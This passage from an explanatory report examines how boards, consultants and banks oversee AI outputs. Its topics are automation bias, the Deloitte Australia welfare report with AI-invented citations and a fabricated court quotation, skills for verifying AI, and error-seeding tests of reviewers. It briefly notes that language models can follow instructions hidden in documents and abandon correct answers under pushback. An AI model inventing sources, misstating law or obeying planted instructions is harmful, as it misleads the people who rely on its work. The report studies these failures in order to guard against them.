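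The protection also has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation. Delaware's highest court found them grossly negligent and refused to treat the presentation as a report they could rely on. A board that approves an acquisition because an AI summary recommends it, without asking how the system reached its valuation, is in a similar position.

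### What would make reliance defensible

Suppose the board of the manufacturer from the payment examples is considering buying a competitor for £30 million. An AI system values the business at £33.3 million and recommends the purchase. The valuation is based on a forecast of £2 million of cash next year, growing by 4% a year indefinitely, and a discount rate of 10% a year. The value is next year's cash divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate, or £2 million / (0.10 − 0.04) = £33.3 million.

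At 2% growth the same formula gives £25 million, and the purchase loses money. The recommendation therefore depends on one assumption, and the directors need to know where it came from. Even with correct arithmetic, the advice is wrong if the system took 4% from the last three years' accounts and most of that growth came from one large contract that has since ended.

To check an AI proposal, a director needs enough finance to ask which assumption matters most and enough knowledge of the industry to doubt the answer, but doesn't need to understand neural networks. If that assumption is a growth rate, the finance director can then verify it against customer contracts.

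The board would also have to show that it chose the system with care. Someone should test the system on past acquisitions whose results the company knows. The test must use deals that could not have been in the model's training data, since a language model may "predict" a famous merger's failure by repeating published accounts of it. A company that has made only six acquisitions will learn little from such a test and should treat the system's valuation as a starting point.

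Finally, the board should record, when it makes the decision, the documents the system received, the model version and instructions, the officer who presented the analysis, the questions directors asked, and the reasons for the decision. The list of documents matters because an AI can analyse its files well and still miss the pension deficit if none of them mentions it. These steps would make it much harder to argue that the directors had handed over their judgement, though they won't guarantee a good purchase.

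### What a recorded AI vote adds

Supporters of an AI vote can point to a weakness in the observer model, which is that whoever presents the system's analysis can soften it or leave it out when it is inconvenient. A vote recorded in the minutes makes the system's position visible before anyone knows the outcome. Directors who disagree have to do so openly, and the company can check years later who was right.

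The check would take a long time. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 issues in 2025, including many reports and routine approvals. If ten issues a year were contested and had a measurable result, it would take five years to collect 50 cases, and the fund would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

A vote also doesn't show how firm the AI's position is. A language model may give different answers to the same question, as the model acting as a cash manager sometimes did. If the company put a proposal to the model ten times and it favoured the proposal six times, the minutes would show one vote in favour, but the directors would learn more from seeing the six-out-of-ten result.

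The main objection is that an AI vote dilutes responsibility. A director who votes for a disastrous acquisition may have to defend that vote in court, while the AI faces no consequences. Its vote can still make the human majority look larger and the decision better considered. Directors also have an incentive to follow the AI, because they can cite its advice if the decision leads to a loss, whereas the minutes would give a claimant strong evidence against them if they had overruled it.

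The other members may also anchor on the AI's position, adjusting too little from the first answer they see. Expertise offers only partial protection. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found that very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Directors usually have less time per decision than radiologists and get slower feedback. At Samruk-Kazyna, they would also be disagreeing with a system that the fund presented to the country's president as a success.

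A board can get almost all the benefit of an AI's vote without giving it one. It can record in its minutes the AI's recommendation, the reasons given and how often the recommendation changed across repeated runs, and require directors to respond to it. This keeps dissent visible and leaves the decision with people who can be held accountable for it.

### Directors first, AI second

Directors who read the AI's recommendation before they have thought about the proposal can still anchor on it, even if the board records the recommendation. A board could instead have each director read the papers without the recommendation and send the company secretary a provisional vote, the main reason for it, and the fact most likely to change it. The secretary would then release the AI's analysis, the board would discuss the differences, and the minutes would record the final votes.

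Before seeing the AI's analysis of the £30 million acquisition, one director might write "yes, if growth is at least 3%". The director would then know to check the AI's 4% growth figure. If the director had seen the AI's £33.3 million valuation first, the price might simply have looked like a bargain.

The evidence for this order is limited and comes from outside boardrooms. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. They tested three designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that required people to give their own answer first. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

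*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer first seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them resist advice in general.

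The German bankers who advised on personal loans also judged each case on their own before seeing the AI's rating. But all of them worked in that order, so their results can't show whether judging first helped.

Taking a provisional vote before seeing the AI's proposal helps a board most when its directors are well informed and its AI is mediocre. If the AI is clearly better than the directors at a narrow task, such as spotting unusual clauses in 400 contracts, making them guess first wastes their time and may make them less willing to accept a correct answer. Provisional votes make most sense for acquisitions, large investments and other decisions where directors know things the system doesn't.

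Comparing provisional and final votes also shows a company how often the AI changed a director's mind, which boards otherwise have no measure of. Where the outcome becomes clear, the company can check whether the change was for the better. If votes never change, the board is paying for advice it doesn't use, but the directors may be adding very little if every vote moves towards the AI.

The procedure works only if the first set of papers does not reflect the AI's view. That is difficult when managers use the same system to draft them, because the choice of figures can influence a reader as much as a recommendation can. The board would then need some evidence from another source, such as the competitor's largest customers or an adviser who has not seen the AI's valuation.

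## A consulting report with invented references

Boards and government departments also act on advice from consultants, who now use AI. In December 2024, Australia's federal employment department hired Deloitte Australia to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. This largely automated system covers about 640,000 job seekers a month and can suspend or cancel their welfare payments if they miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance on 18 June 2025 and a final report on 4 July. Tadros and Karp (2025) put the price at A$440,000 in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*.

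### How an outsider noticed

The final report cited a 2021 book about Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. Chris Rudge, a welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, had never heard of it. He thought it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", according to 1News' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). Crawford confirmed that the book did not exist.

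According to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review asked about four suspect references on 22 August and about a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, five days later. The case concerned Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. Deloitte's report included an invented quotation from "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders have no such paragraphs.

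The invented passage stated a general rule that the government cannot lawfully reduce someone's entitlements based on an assumption unsupported by evidence. The judge's finding was narrower. She wrote, in notes to orders that ended the case by consent, that nothing before the decision-maker could support the debt against Ms Amato. Rudge considered the invented passage worse than the invented books because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

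### Two formatting tasks

Deloitte described how it had used AI in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to one use of AI, a ChatGPT-based tool on its own cloud account that helped analyse computer code. The errors came from two other tasks, which Deloitte's team did just before delivery with ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The team used these tools to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format citations" from a source list and draft footnotes.

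A model completing a citation has to fill in whatever is missing, and a model shortening a legal summary can change what the judge held. Both tasks sound clerical, which may be why the team checked the results too lightly. Each completed footnote was a proposal, and Deloitte accepted all of them at once when it issued the report.

Deloitte's account may also be incomplete. Two footnotes in the July version contained web addresses with stray fragments such as "+2" after a site's name. These fragments resemble the source labels in ChatGPT's answers to web searches, so someone may have copied references from a chatbot rather than only using it to format existing ones. Confirming this would require the prompts.

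### Where a check should have caught the errors

| Stage | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's team | Staff had training in checking AI output against sources; their review fixed some errors but not all | Nobody compared every finished footnote with the source list |
| Deloitte's oversight | The chief executive later admitted a failure of review and oversight | Whoever approved the report did not ask for proof of that comparison |
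| The department, 1 July | An official listed nine problems with links and three with page numbers | Nobody looked up references that had no link |

In its apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It has not said publicly which step failed. The earlier letter gave the somewhat different impression that the team had reviewed the output as its training required but missed some errors.

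Deloitte's team was best placed to catch the invented books because it had both the source list and the finished footnotes. Software could have flagged any title that appeared only in the footnotes, without anyone needing to know welfare law. To check the quotation, someone only had to open the court's orders and look for paragraph 25.

The department also had a chance to catch the invented references. The invented Crawford book was already in the second footnote of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), 16 days before the final report. The official checked formatting on 1 July, and the invented works had no links, so a broken link could not have exposed them.

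A client that pays for assurance should not have to redo the work, but it can check a sample of the references. When the department later checked the final report's footnotes, it could not find the sources for about 20 of roughly 140 entries. A random sample of ten would have had about an 80% chance of including at least one of them.

### The corrected version and the refund

On 22 August, Deloitte assured the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list, but the court quotation soon showed that this was wrong. Letters in the department's second release show that Deloitte had not told the department that AI caused the errors. On 8 September, the department asked for the final instalment back. Deloitte repaid A$97,587, just over a fifth of the fee.

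The new version appeared on 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of Australia. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. Deloitte now disclosed its use of GPT-4o in the methodology section of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), but only for the code analysis the department had approved. The note on corrections does not mention AI, so a reader could learn that Deloitte had used a language model without learning that one had caused the errors.

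Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a full review of the citations, but more corrections followed on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The corrected report still dates the proceedings of a 2021 conference to 2001.

*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) adds that the responsible partner was leaving the firm and that the department's secretary believed Deloitte had disciplined staff. The Finance Department learned of the errors from the media, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. It then asked all federal agencies that had hired Deloitte in the past year whether they had concerns.

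### Three checks on an AI-written text

Each of these checks needs a different kind of reviewer.

| Check | Who or what can do it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Software that matches author, title, year and identifier against catalogues; a junior follows up what it can't find | A real source that does not support the claim |
| Does it say what the text claims? | A trained junior who opens the cited page, with AI's help if the source is freely available | A misreading that only a specialist would notice |
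| Does the conclusion follow? | A subject expert | Evidence the expert never sees |

People are inconsistent at the first check. Five footnotes in Deloitte's report gave the same wrong number for an ombudsman's report, but the department's checker flagged three and marked the other two "accurate". Software that compared every detail would have treated all five alike. In three places Deloitte gave *Amato* a citation that belongs to an unrelated migration case, which a program would have passed if it tested only whether the citation existed.

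Software is also getting better at the second check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test on 6,350 miscitations in which automated verification was nearly perfect when the source was openly accessible. Accuracy fell to 66–80% when the source was behind a paywall, as many legal journals and books are.

One of Deloitte's references shows how the checks work together. The report cited a nonexistent article, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State", attributed to the welfare law scholar Terry Carney. A search of the same journal issue finds a real article by Carney, "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?", so a junior could correct the title in a few minutes.

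Deloitte had cited Carney in support of rebuilding the welfare system's software as modules that staff can change separately. The journalist pointed out that Carney's article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", or roughly, overly rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that Carney objects to inflexible systems and that modules would make the system more flexible. But even on Deloitte's account, Carney supports only the objection to inflexibility, and the case for modules is Deloitte's own. A junior who read the article alongside the recommendation could have asked where Carney proposes modules.

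Judging whether the recommendation follows requires knowledge of both software and welfare administration. Modules make rules easier to change, but a government could use them to make the rules harsher. The recommendation may well be right, but Carney's article does little to support it. Deloitte's code review provides a better argument, because it found business rules scattered across several layers of code, where changing one could disrupt others.

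### Whether the findings were unaffected

Deloitte has consistently said that the corrections did not change its findings. This is plausible for the central finding, that the department could not trace the system's automated decisions back to the law that authorised them, because the evidence for it did not depend on the invented references. Deloitte based the finding on interviews, internal documents and a comparison of 368 business rules with the computer code, in which only 83 rules, or 23%, fully met the test.

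However, the interview records and the code are not public, so readers have to trust that Deloitte checked them properly. The academic footnotes were among the few parts an outsider could verify, and they included invented references. Deloitte also acknowledges that matching rules to code was somewhat subjective, and GPT-4o helped assess how well the code matched the requirements. An official deciding how to rebuild the system would have good reason to ask for a sample of those 368 comparisons.

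The defence is weaker for claims about how a good compliance system should work, because Deloitte drew on academic literature for these. It had cited the invented Crawford book in six footnotes, with a different page range each time. In August it proposed replacing all six with one real book chapter and gave no page numbers. Its main proposed replacement for an invented article about lessons from social security was a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If a conclusion stays the same after such a swap, the original citation probably wasn't supporting it. Rudge called the citations "tokens of legitimacy", meaning works that Deloitte had cited but not read.

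A conclusion can also be unsound when its references are real. The corrected report puts the welfare system's accuracy at over 99.9% and calls it "demonstrably more accurate" than manual processing, for which it gives an error rate of 5% to 6.5%. The manual error rate comes from real papers on spreadsheet errors. But the 99.9% figure accounts only for errors that someone has identified, and the same report describes two faults that went undetected for more than five years, so the system's true accuracy is unknown. Checking the sources would not reveal this problem, but an expert could find it by asking how the department detects errors.

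### Similar failures since then

Deloitte had a second case within months. Paoli (2025) reported that the firm's health report for a Canadian province cited nonexistent studies under real researchers' names.

In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) dates its publication to October 2025, the month Deloitte's refund made news. KPMG could have checked its claims about UBS by emailing the bank before publication, just as a company can check with a supplier by ringing a known number.

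In July, PwC became the last of the Big Four accounting firms to be caught publishing AI hallucinations, according to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (Irish Times, 2026) describes publications meant to attract consulting work in the Middle East. One of their made-up sources had a web address ending in "chatgpt.com". In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported that an Accenture paper was accused of including as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

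These were consulting and marketing documents, not audits or company accounts. The opinion piece *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) treats such failures as a warning for auditing. The link is reasonable, since some of these firms also audit the world's largest companies, but it is indirect. Audits go through more formal review than marketing papers. But audit files are confidential, so a reader like Rudge would be unlikely to come across an invented source in one.

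It is hard to tell how much the firms have changed. In its letters to the department, Deloitte described a one-off review and unspecified "appropriate actions", but no permanent new check on citations. KPMG withdrew one bad report, which reveals little about how it will check the next one.

### How often models invent references now

The models behind MyAssist are old. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. For GPT-4o, the rate was 6% on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. Australian welfare law is probably closer to the less familiar topics. Deloitte's team gave its tools a source list, though, so these rates do not apply directly to its report.

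Results for newer models vary widely with the model and the task. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of citations were false. Web search helps a lot, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models still made up 3% to 13% of web addresses even when they had real search results. At those rates, a report with 140 linked references would contain between 4 and 18 invented addresses.

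Those tests date from April 2026 or earlier, and the latest models may well do better. But even if a model invents one reference in 200, a report with 140 references has about a 50% chance of containing at least one invented one. Reviewers tend to miss errors that rare, so software should match the references against a catalogue, and the junior can spend their time opening the sources.

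## The skills needed to verify AI outputs, and how to test for them

Checking the references in Deloitte's report required software, a junior employee and a subject expert, as well as someone with the authority to hold the report back. When American bank supervisors told banks how to review financial models in 2011, they called this mix of ability and authority "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model by people with the competence, independence and influence to get it changed.

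### Effective challenge in 2011 and now

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance known as SR 11-7 in 2011. It said that effective challenge depends on reviewers' competence, influence and incentives. Competent reviewers know enough about modelling to criticise the work. Their influence comes from formal authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers. Their incentives are better if they are separate from the developers and if the bank's pay and culture reward criticism.

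Suppose an analyst discovers that a bank built its loan model entirely on data from years of low interest rates. If the analyst has no influence, the bank will launch the model anyway and put the objection in an appendix. An analyst whose bonus depends on the launch date may not raise the objection at all.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge, and the people who carry it out should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "organizational standing and influence".

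The definition no longer includes incentives, although the guidance later mentions them as a possible source of conflict between developers and reviewers. The omission is unfortunate because a reviewer in a separate department can still have a bonus that rewards quick approvals. MSP Advisory recommended the older definition's three elements to the FSB: "competence, influence, and incentives independent of the builder".

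The new guidance is also more lenient. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, a model's validation is judged by how rigorous the review was, regardless of the bank's organisational structure. This makes sense for a bank with three modellers, but a large bank could use it to justify keeping its reviewers too close to its developers.

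The biggest gap in the guidance is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not a language model that writes the credit memo. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An American bank with a fraud agent could therefore argue that both the agent and the simple blocking rules it writes are excluded. For systems outside the guidance, the bank has to rely on its general risk management.

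In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by August. In the meantime, banks can sensibly apply effective challenge to language models. Independence and influence mean the same thing for any model, but the competence part needs more work.

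### What a reviewer has to know

People who check AI proposals about money repeatedly need five technical skills. The examples below are invented, except for the energy bill, which is adapted from a fictional case in *Enabling finance insight*, a report by the accountancy bodies ACCA and CA ANZ.

| Skill | What the AI or its supplier says | What a skilled reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | A customer's £50,000 deposit is revenue | The company has delivered nothing yet, so it still owes the customer the goods or the money |
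| Tracing data to its source | Sales grew by 6% | This year's figure includes a business the company bought in March, and last year's doesn't |
| Reading error rates | The tool finds 95% of duplicate invoices | The supplier hasn't said how many good invoices it flags |
| Building an independent test | A cold winter explains a 15% rise in energy costs | Meter readings rose just as much in mild weeks |
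| Knowing how language models fail | A loan agreement caps the company's debt at 3.5 times earnings | An appendix contains an exception that the summary omits |

Error rates mislead people who are otherwise good with numbers. Suppose one invoice in 200 is a duplicate, and a tool catches about 48 of every 50 duplicates but wrongly flags 2% of the other invoices. Out of 10,000 invoices, it flags about 48 duplicates and 199 good ones, so only about one flag in five is right. The tool may still be worth buying, but the company needs someone to clear the 199 false alarms, and that person will soon expect each new flag to be false.

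An independent test is often simple. In ACCA and CA ANZ's fictional case, the analyst accepted the AI's explanation of a cold winter because it was plausible, and the company kept paying for inefficient machinery. The analyst could have tested the explanation by comparing energy use in cold and mild weeks, which would have taken perhaps half an hour. Asking the AI for more detail would only have produced a longer version of the same explanation.

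Language models have some failings that human colleagues mostly don't. They can invent details, give inconsistent answers, follow instructions hidden in documents, and change their answers when a user pushes back. A reviewer who asks "are you sure?" may feel they have checked the answer, but the model might withdraw a correct figure or defend a wrong one. The reviewer can check the figure against its source, such as the loan agreement.

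ACCA and CA ANZ advise treating specific names, dates, laws and web addresses as high-risk, and allowing more time for checking than for prompting when accuracy matters. This is decent advice, but it wouldn't help a reviewer notice the missing exception, because nothing in the summary looks suspicious. The reviewer has to know that loan agreements usually have exceptions. Knowledge of models also goes out of date quickly, so refresher courses should use recent mistakes by the firm's own system.

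### What the organisation has to supply

Skilled reviewers can't do much if their employer gives them no chance to use their skills. Suppose an insurer's AI proposes settlements for storm damage, and a claims handler notices that it undervalues older roofs.

The handler needs the authority to change the amount and to hold similar claims until someone has looked into the problem. She also needs time. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, she can do 28 in a seven-hour day, so if the insurer sends her 80 claims, most won't be properly reviewed. To be independent, she must not report to the team that built the tool. The insurer can give her the right incentives by judging her on the underpayments she misses as well as the number of claims she closes.

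Escalation and records matter when a problem affects more than one claim. A handler who finds a third undervalued roof should know whom to call, and that person should have to respond by a set time. If the insurer keeps the original proposals, the changes and the reasons for them, it can also check whether other handlers have been correcting the same mistake for months without reporting it.

A team can share much of this. One statistician can calculate error rates for several departments, a data specialist can trace where the roof prices came from, and internal audit can check the records. Someone other than the handler can have authority to change the model, as long as the handler can pause a payment.

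The person reviewing the claim needs some domain knowledge, a rough idea of how the AI fails, time to open the evidence and the power to stop the payment. The statistician can help only after somebody notices that the roofs look odd. If the handler notices but can't hold the payment, her warning may arrive after the customer has accepted too little.

Independence is the one requirement that limits how many roles one person should hold. An engineer who built the tool may know its weaknesses better than anyone. The engineer should explain them to the handler but should not approve the tool. A firm with five employees can't separate every role, though it could ask its outside accountant to check a sample.

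### Training for staff, specialists and boards

The FSB's June 2026 draft recommended different training for different groups. All staff should learn to recognise inappropriate uses, automation errors, unusual model behaviour and their own tendency to rely too much on AI. Developers, validators, risk managers, auditors and compliance teams need expertise specific to their roles, for example in models whose performance drifts as the data changes. Boards and senior managers need enough training to make informed decisions about AI's risks and opportunities. The FSB also wants firms to include lessons from incidents and near misses in their training.

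One FSB case study describes large financial groups whose directors and senior managers took master classes in AI. Their staff attended "bootcamps" to become what the FSB calls "hybrid" professionals, who combine knowledge of the business with AI development skills. Other institutions added AI to their existing processes, taught general AI literacy and restricted staff to approved tools.

Hybrid staff should be good at building tests, and they can explain to a statistician why an old roof is different. But the case study presents them as a way of transforming the business, and learning to develop AI doesn't automatically teach people to doubt it. A hybrid underwriter who has built an underwriting agent has a personal stake in its success. Hybrid staff would protect firms better if they reviewed one another's systems.

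The case study doesn't report whether the training helped anyone catch more errors. The groups set targets for productivity, cost and staff capacity, and admitted that suitable measures were hard to find. Separately, the draft rightly advises firms to assess whether human overseers are effective, but it says little about how to measure this beyond looking for suspicious patterns of approvals and overrides.

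### How finance professionals rate themselves

ACCA and CA ANZ surveyed 1,600 finance professionals worldwide and also held interviews and roundtable discussions. Respondents rated their own proficiency in 16 technical skills and said which would be critical for future success. The skill covering generative AI was listed as "working with GenAI tools".

| Skill | No skill or only basic skill | Critical for future success |
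|---|---|---|
| Working with generative AI tools | 72% | 46% |
| Predictive analytics | 66% | 24% |
| Data governance and ethics | 41% | 19% |
| Data storytelling and executive communication | 40% | 31% |
| Statistical analysis | 34% | 14% |
| Data visualisation | 30% | 27% |

The main gap is in the first row. Of the respondents, 34% reported no skill with generative AI tools and 38% only basic skill, yet more of them considered this skill critical than any other. Predictive analytics has a similar but smaller gap.

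These figures are useful for gauging confidence, but they don't measure the ability to verify AI outputs. Someone who writes excellent prompts might approve the £50,000 deposit as revenue, while an accountant who has never used a chatbot would correct it. People also rate their own skills unreliably. Both bodies sell qualifications and training, so they have a commercial interest in finding a skills gap, although the gap is plausible.

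The lower rows are more worrying for verification, because only 14% consider statistical analysis critical and a reviewer needs some of it to interpret an error rate. In a separate question about which non-technical skills are gaining importance, the top two answers were communicating complex data (49%) and critical thinking about the limits of data (45%). Only 22% chose comfort with ambiguity and probability, and the same share chose understanding cognitive biases. Finance professionals seem readier to explain an AI's results to others than to work out how often those results are wrong.

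The Financial Services Skills Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Report 2025* estimates that 160,000 of the roughly one million people who work in British financial services need urgent upskilling. It also cites a 35-point gap between the demand for AI-related skills and the supply. A bank could close that gap by hiring people who build agents and still lack people with the time or knowledge to check them.

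### The AI literacy duty in the EU

European firms have a legal duty to support their staff's AI literacy, but it became weaker in 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

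Organisations must now take measures to help employees and others who act for them develop AI literacy. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the German learning platform AI Campus, explains that they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. AI Campus welcomed the change as pragmatic and stressed that the duty remains mandatory.

A bank that gives its staff a sensible course suited to their work could probably satisfy Article 4 even if some of them still approve everything the AI proposes. The bank will need more once the Act's oversight duties apply to its credit-scoring systems in December 2027. Certificates from a general AI literacy course would be poor evidence that its overseers are competent.

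### When juniors no longer do the work

Many senior accountants learned to spot wrong entries by making thousands of entries themselves, which their successors may never do. AI can improve what juniors produce faster than it improves what they can do unaided, a problem Sisodia calls the AI Apprenticeship Paradox.

The most relevant evidence from finance is *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of an accounting firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting. As the accountants came to rely on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing and assessed its output less carefully. Their skills eroded, and neither they nor their managers recognised it at the time. The study covers only one firm, and the software predates language models, but the work included the same kind of decision that the bakery's mixer required.

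Experiments in education have found similar results. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than those without one, but did 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A firm could similarly set up its software to show a junior the relevant accounting rule before the proposed entry.

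Experienced people may lose skills too. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to detect growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences in patients or workloads may explain some of the drop.

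Sisodia cites good evidence on the other side, a large field study of customer-support workers in which novices gained much more from an AI assistant than experienced workers did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who ran the study, think the assistant passed on the best workers' habits. They also found that workers who had used it kept some of their improvement during software outages, which suggests they had learned something. But support agents find out within minutes whether an answer satisfied the customer, while a junior accountant may never find out that they misclassified a mixer.

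Juniors never learned much from some of the work that AI now does, such as copying invoice numbers into a spreadsheet. The loss of practice matters where juniors used to make judgements and a senior explained what they had got wrong.

They also need a job in which to learn. Sisodia reports an American payroll study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The figure is not specific to finance, and Sisodia rightly warns against using it as a forecast for accounting or investment banking. But a firm that saves money by hiring fewer juniors may in ten years have too few people who can challenge its software's outputs.

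The group AI Standards Lab raised this shortage in its response to the FSB's draft. It proposed that firms regularly test how well staff perform without AI, just as they monitor their models. It also proposed that if a firm's emergency plan relies on staff taking over manually, the firm should have to demonstrate that they still can. The second proposal could take fairly little work to apply. For example, a treasury team could prepare one day's payments by hand each quarter, in a test environment, and see who gets stuck.

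For routine work, a junior accountant who handles 60 entries a day could code six of them from the invoices before seeing the AI's proposals, which would take 18 minutes at three minutes each. A senior then settles any disagreements and explains the rule. This gives the junior some practice and the firm a small blind sample of the software's accuracy, though the sample is useful only if someone picks the six entries at random.

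### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to plant errors among the real proposals and count how many the reviewer finds. Airports test baggage screeners this way by occasionally adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. Many companies test their employees similarly with fake phishing emails.

Suppose a finance department plants 50 wrong proposals over several months and its reviewers catch 40. Their observed catch rate is 80%, but luck affects that figure. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 67% to 89%. The calculation assumes that the planted errors are roughly equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't change the chance of catching another.

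| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If the reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors and found 12 real ones in the same period, there were about 15 real errors in total and the department missed about three. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. It works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

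The department also has to measure false overrides, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 50 errors. It can include 500 proposals in the test that someone has already confirmed are correct. If reviewers reject ten of them, the false override rate is 2%.

### Making the errors realistic

The obvious source of errors to plant in a test is the firm's own record of AI mistakes. These are more realistic than invented errors, such as a changed digit in an account number, which may be too easy to catch. But the record contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so a test built from it will tend to overstate the reviewers' skill. The firm should add errors that came to light in other ways, such as through a supplier's complaint, a customer's appeal or an external audit.

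The firm should also report the results by type of error. The 80% caught might consist of all 30 wrong amounts but only 10 of 20 misread contracts. Most of the training budget should then go on contracts, which would not be clear from the overall figure. To test for omissions, the firm can leave a proposed accrual out of a copy of the accounts and see whether the controller asks about it.

Too many planted errors make the test less realistic. In a payment system that gets five proposals in 1,000 wrong, adding 50 errors to a batch of 1,000 makes mistakes 11 times as common, and people tend to search more carefully when there is more to find. Planting only five per 1,000 is closer to normal, but then the firm needs 10,000 proposals to include 50 planted errors. A manager who releases 40 payments a day would take 250 working days to review them.

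Most firms will have to pool results from several reviewers or accept a somewhat artificial test. The artificial test still has some value as an upper limit on the share of errors reviewers catch. If they miss half the errors when errors are common, they are unlikely to do better when errors are rare.

Planted errors can also keep people alert by giving them something to catch. This helps the firm, but the catch rate measured during the tests may not last once they stop. A firm that is satisfied with the result should therefore keep running the tests.

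### Fairness to the people being tested

The firm should tell staff that it plants errors, how it will use the results and who will see them, but it doesn't need to say when the errors will arrive. Secret tests might measure ordinary behaviour slightly better at first, but staff will find out, and people who feel tricked have little reason to report their own mistakes. Depending on the country, the firm may also have to consult staff representatives or carry out a data protection assessment before it monitors individuals.

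Small samples are a poor basis for judging individuals. A reviewer who catches eight of ten errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so ranking that person above a colleague who caught seven would be close to random. Reviewers also face different cases and workloads. Someone who missed four errors at the end of a day with 80 claims may simply have had too many claims to check.

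After a bad test result, the firm should first look at the workload, the screen and the training. Individual consequences make sense when someone repeatedly approves proposals without opening any evidence, which the firm can usually see in its logs without planting errors. If the firm ties bonuses to catching planted errors, staff will learn to recognise them, perhaps by their suspiciously round amounts, and pay less attention to other proposals.

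### Getting the errors out again

A planted error must never move money, harm a customer or end up in the accounts. Planting errors in a copy of the system is safest, but reviewers may behave differently if they know it is a copy. In the live system, the firm can give each planted payment a hidden identifier that causes the bank connection to block it, even if every reviewer approves it. The firm should test that block before it plants the first error.

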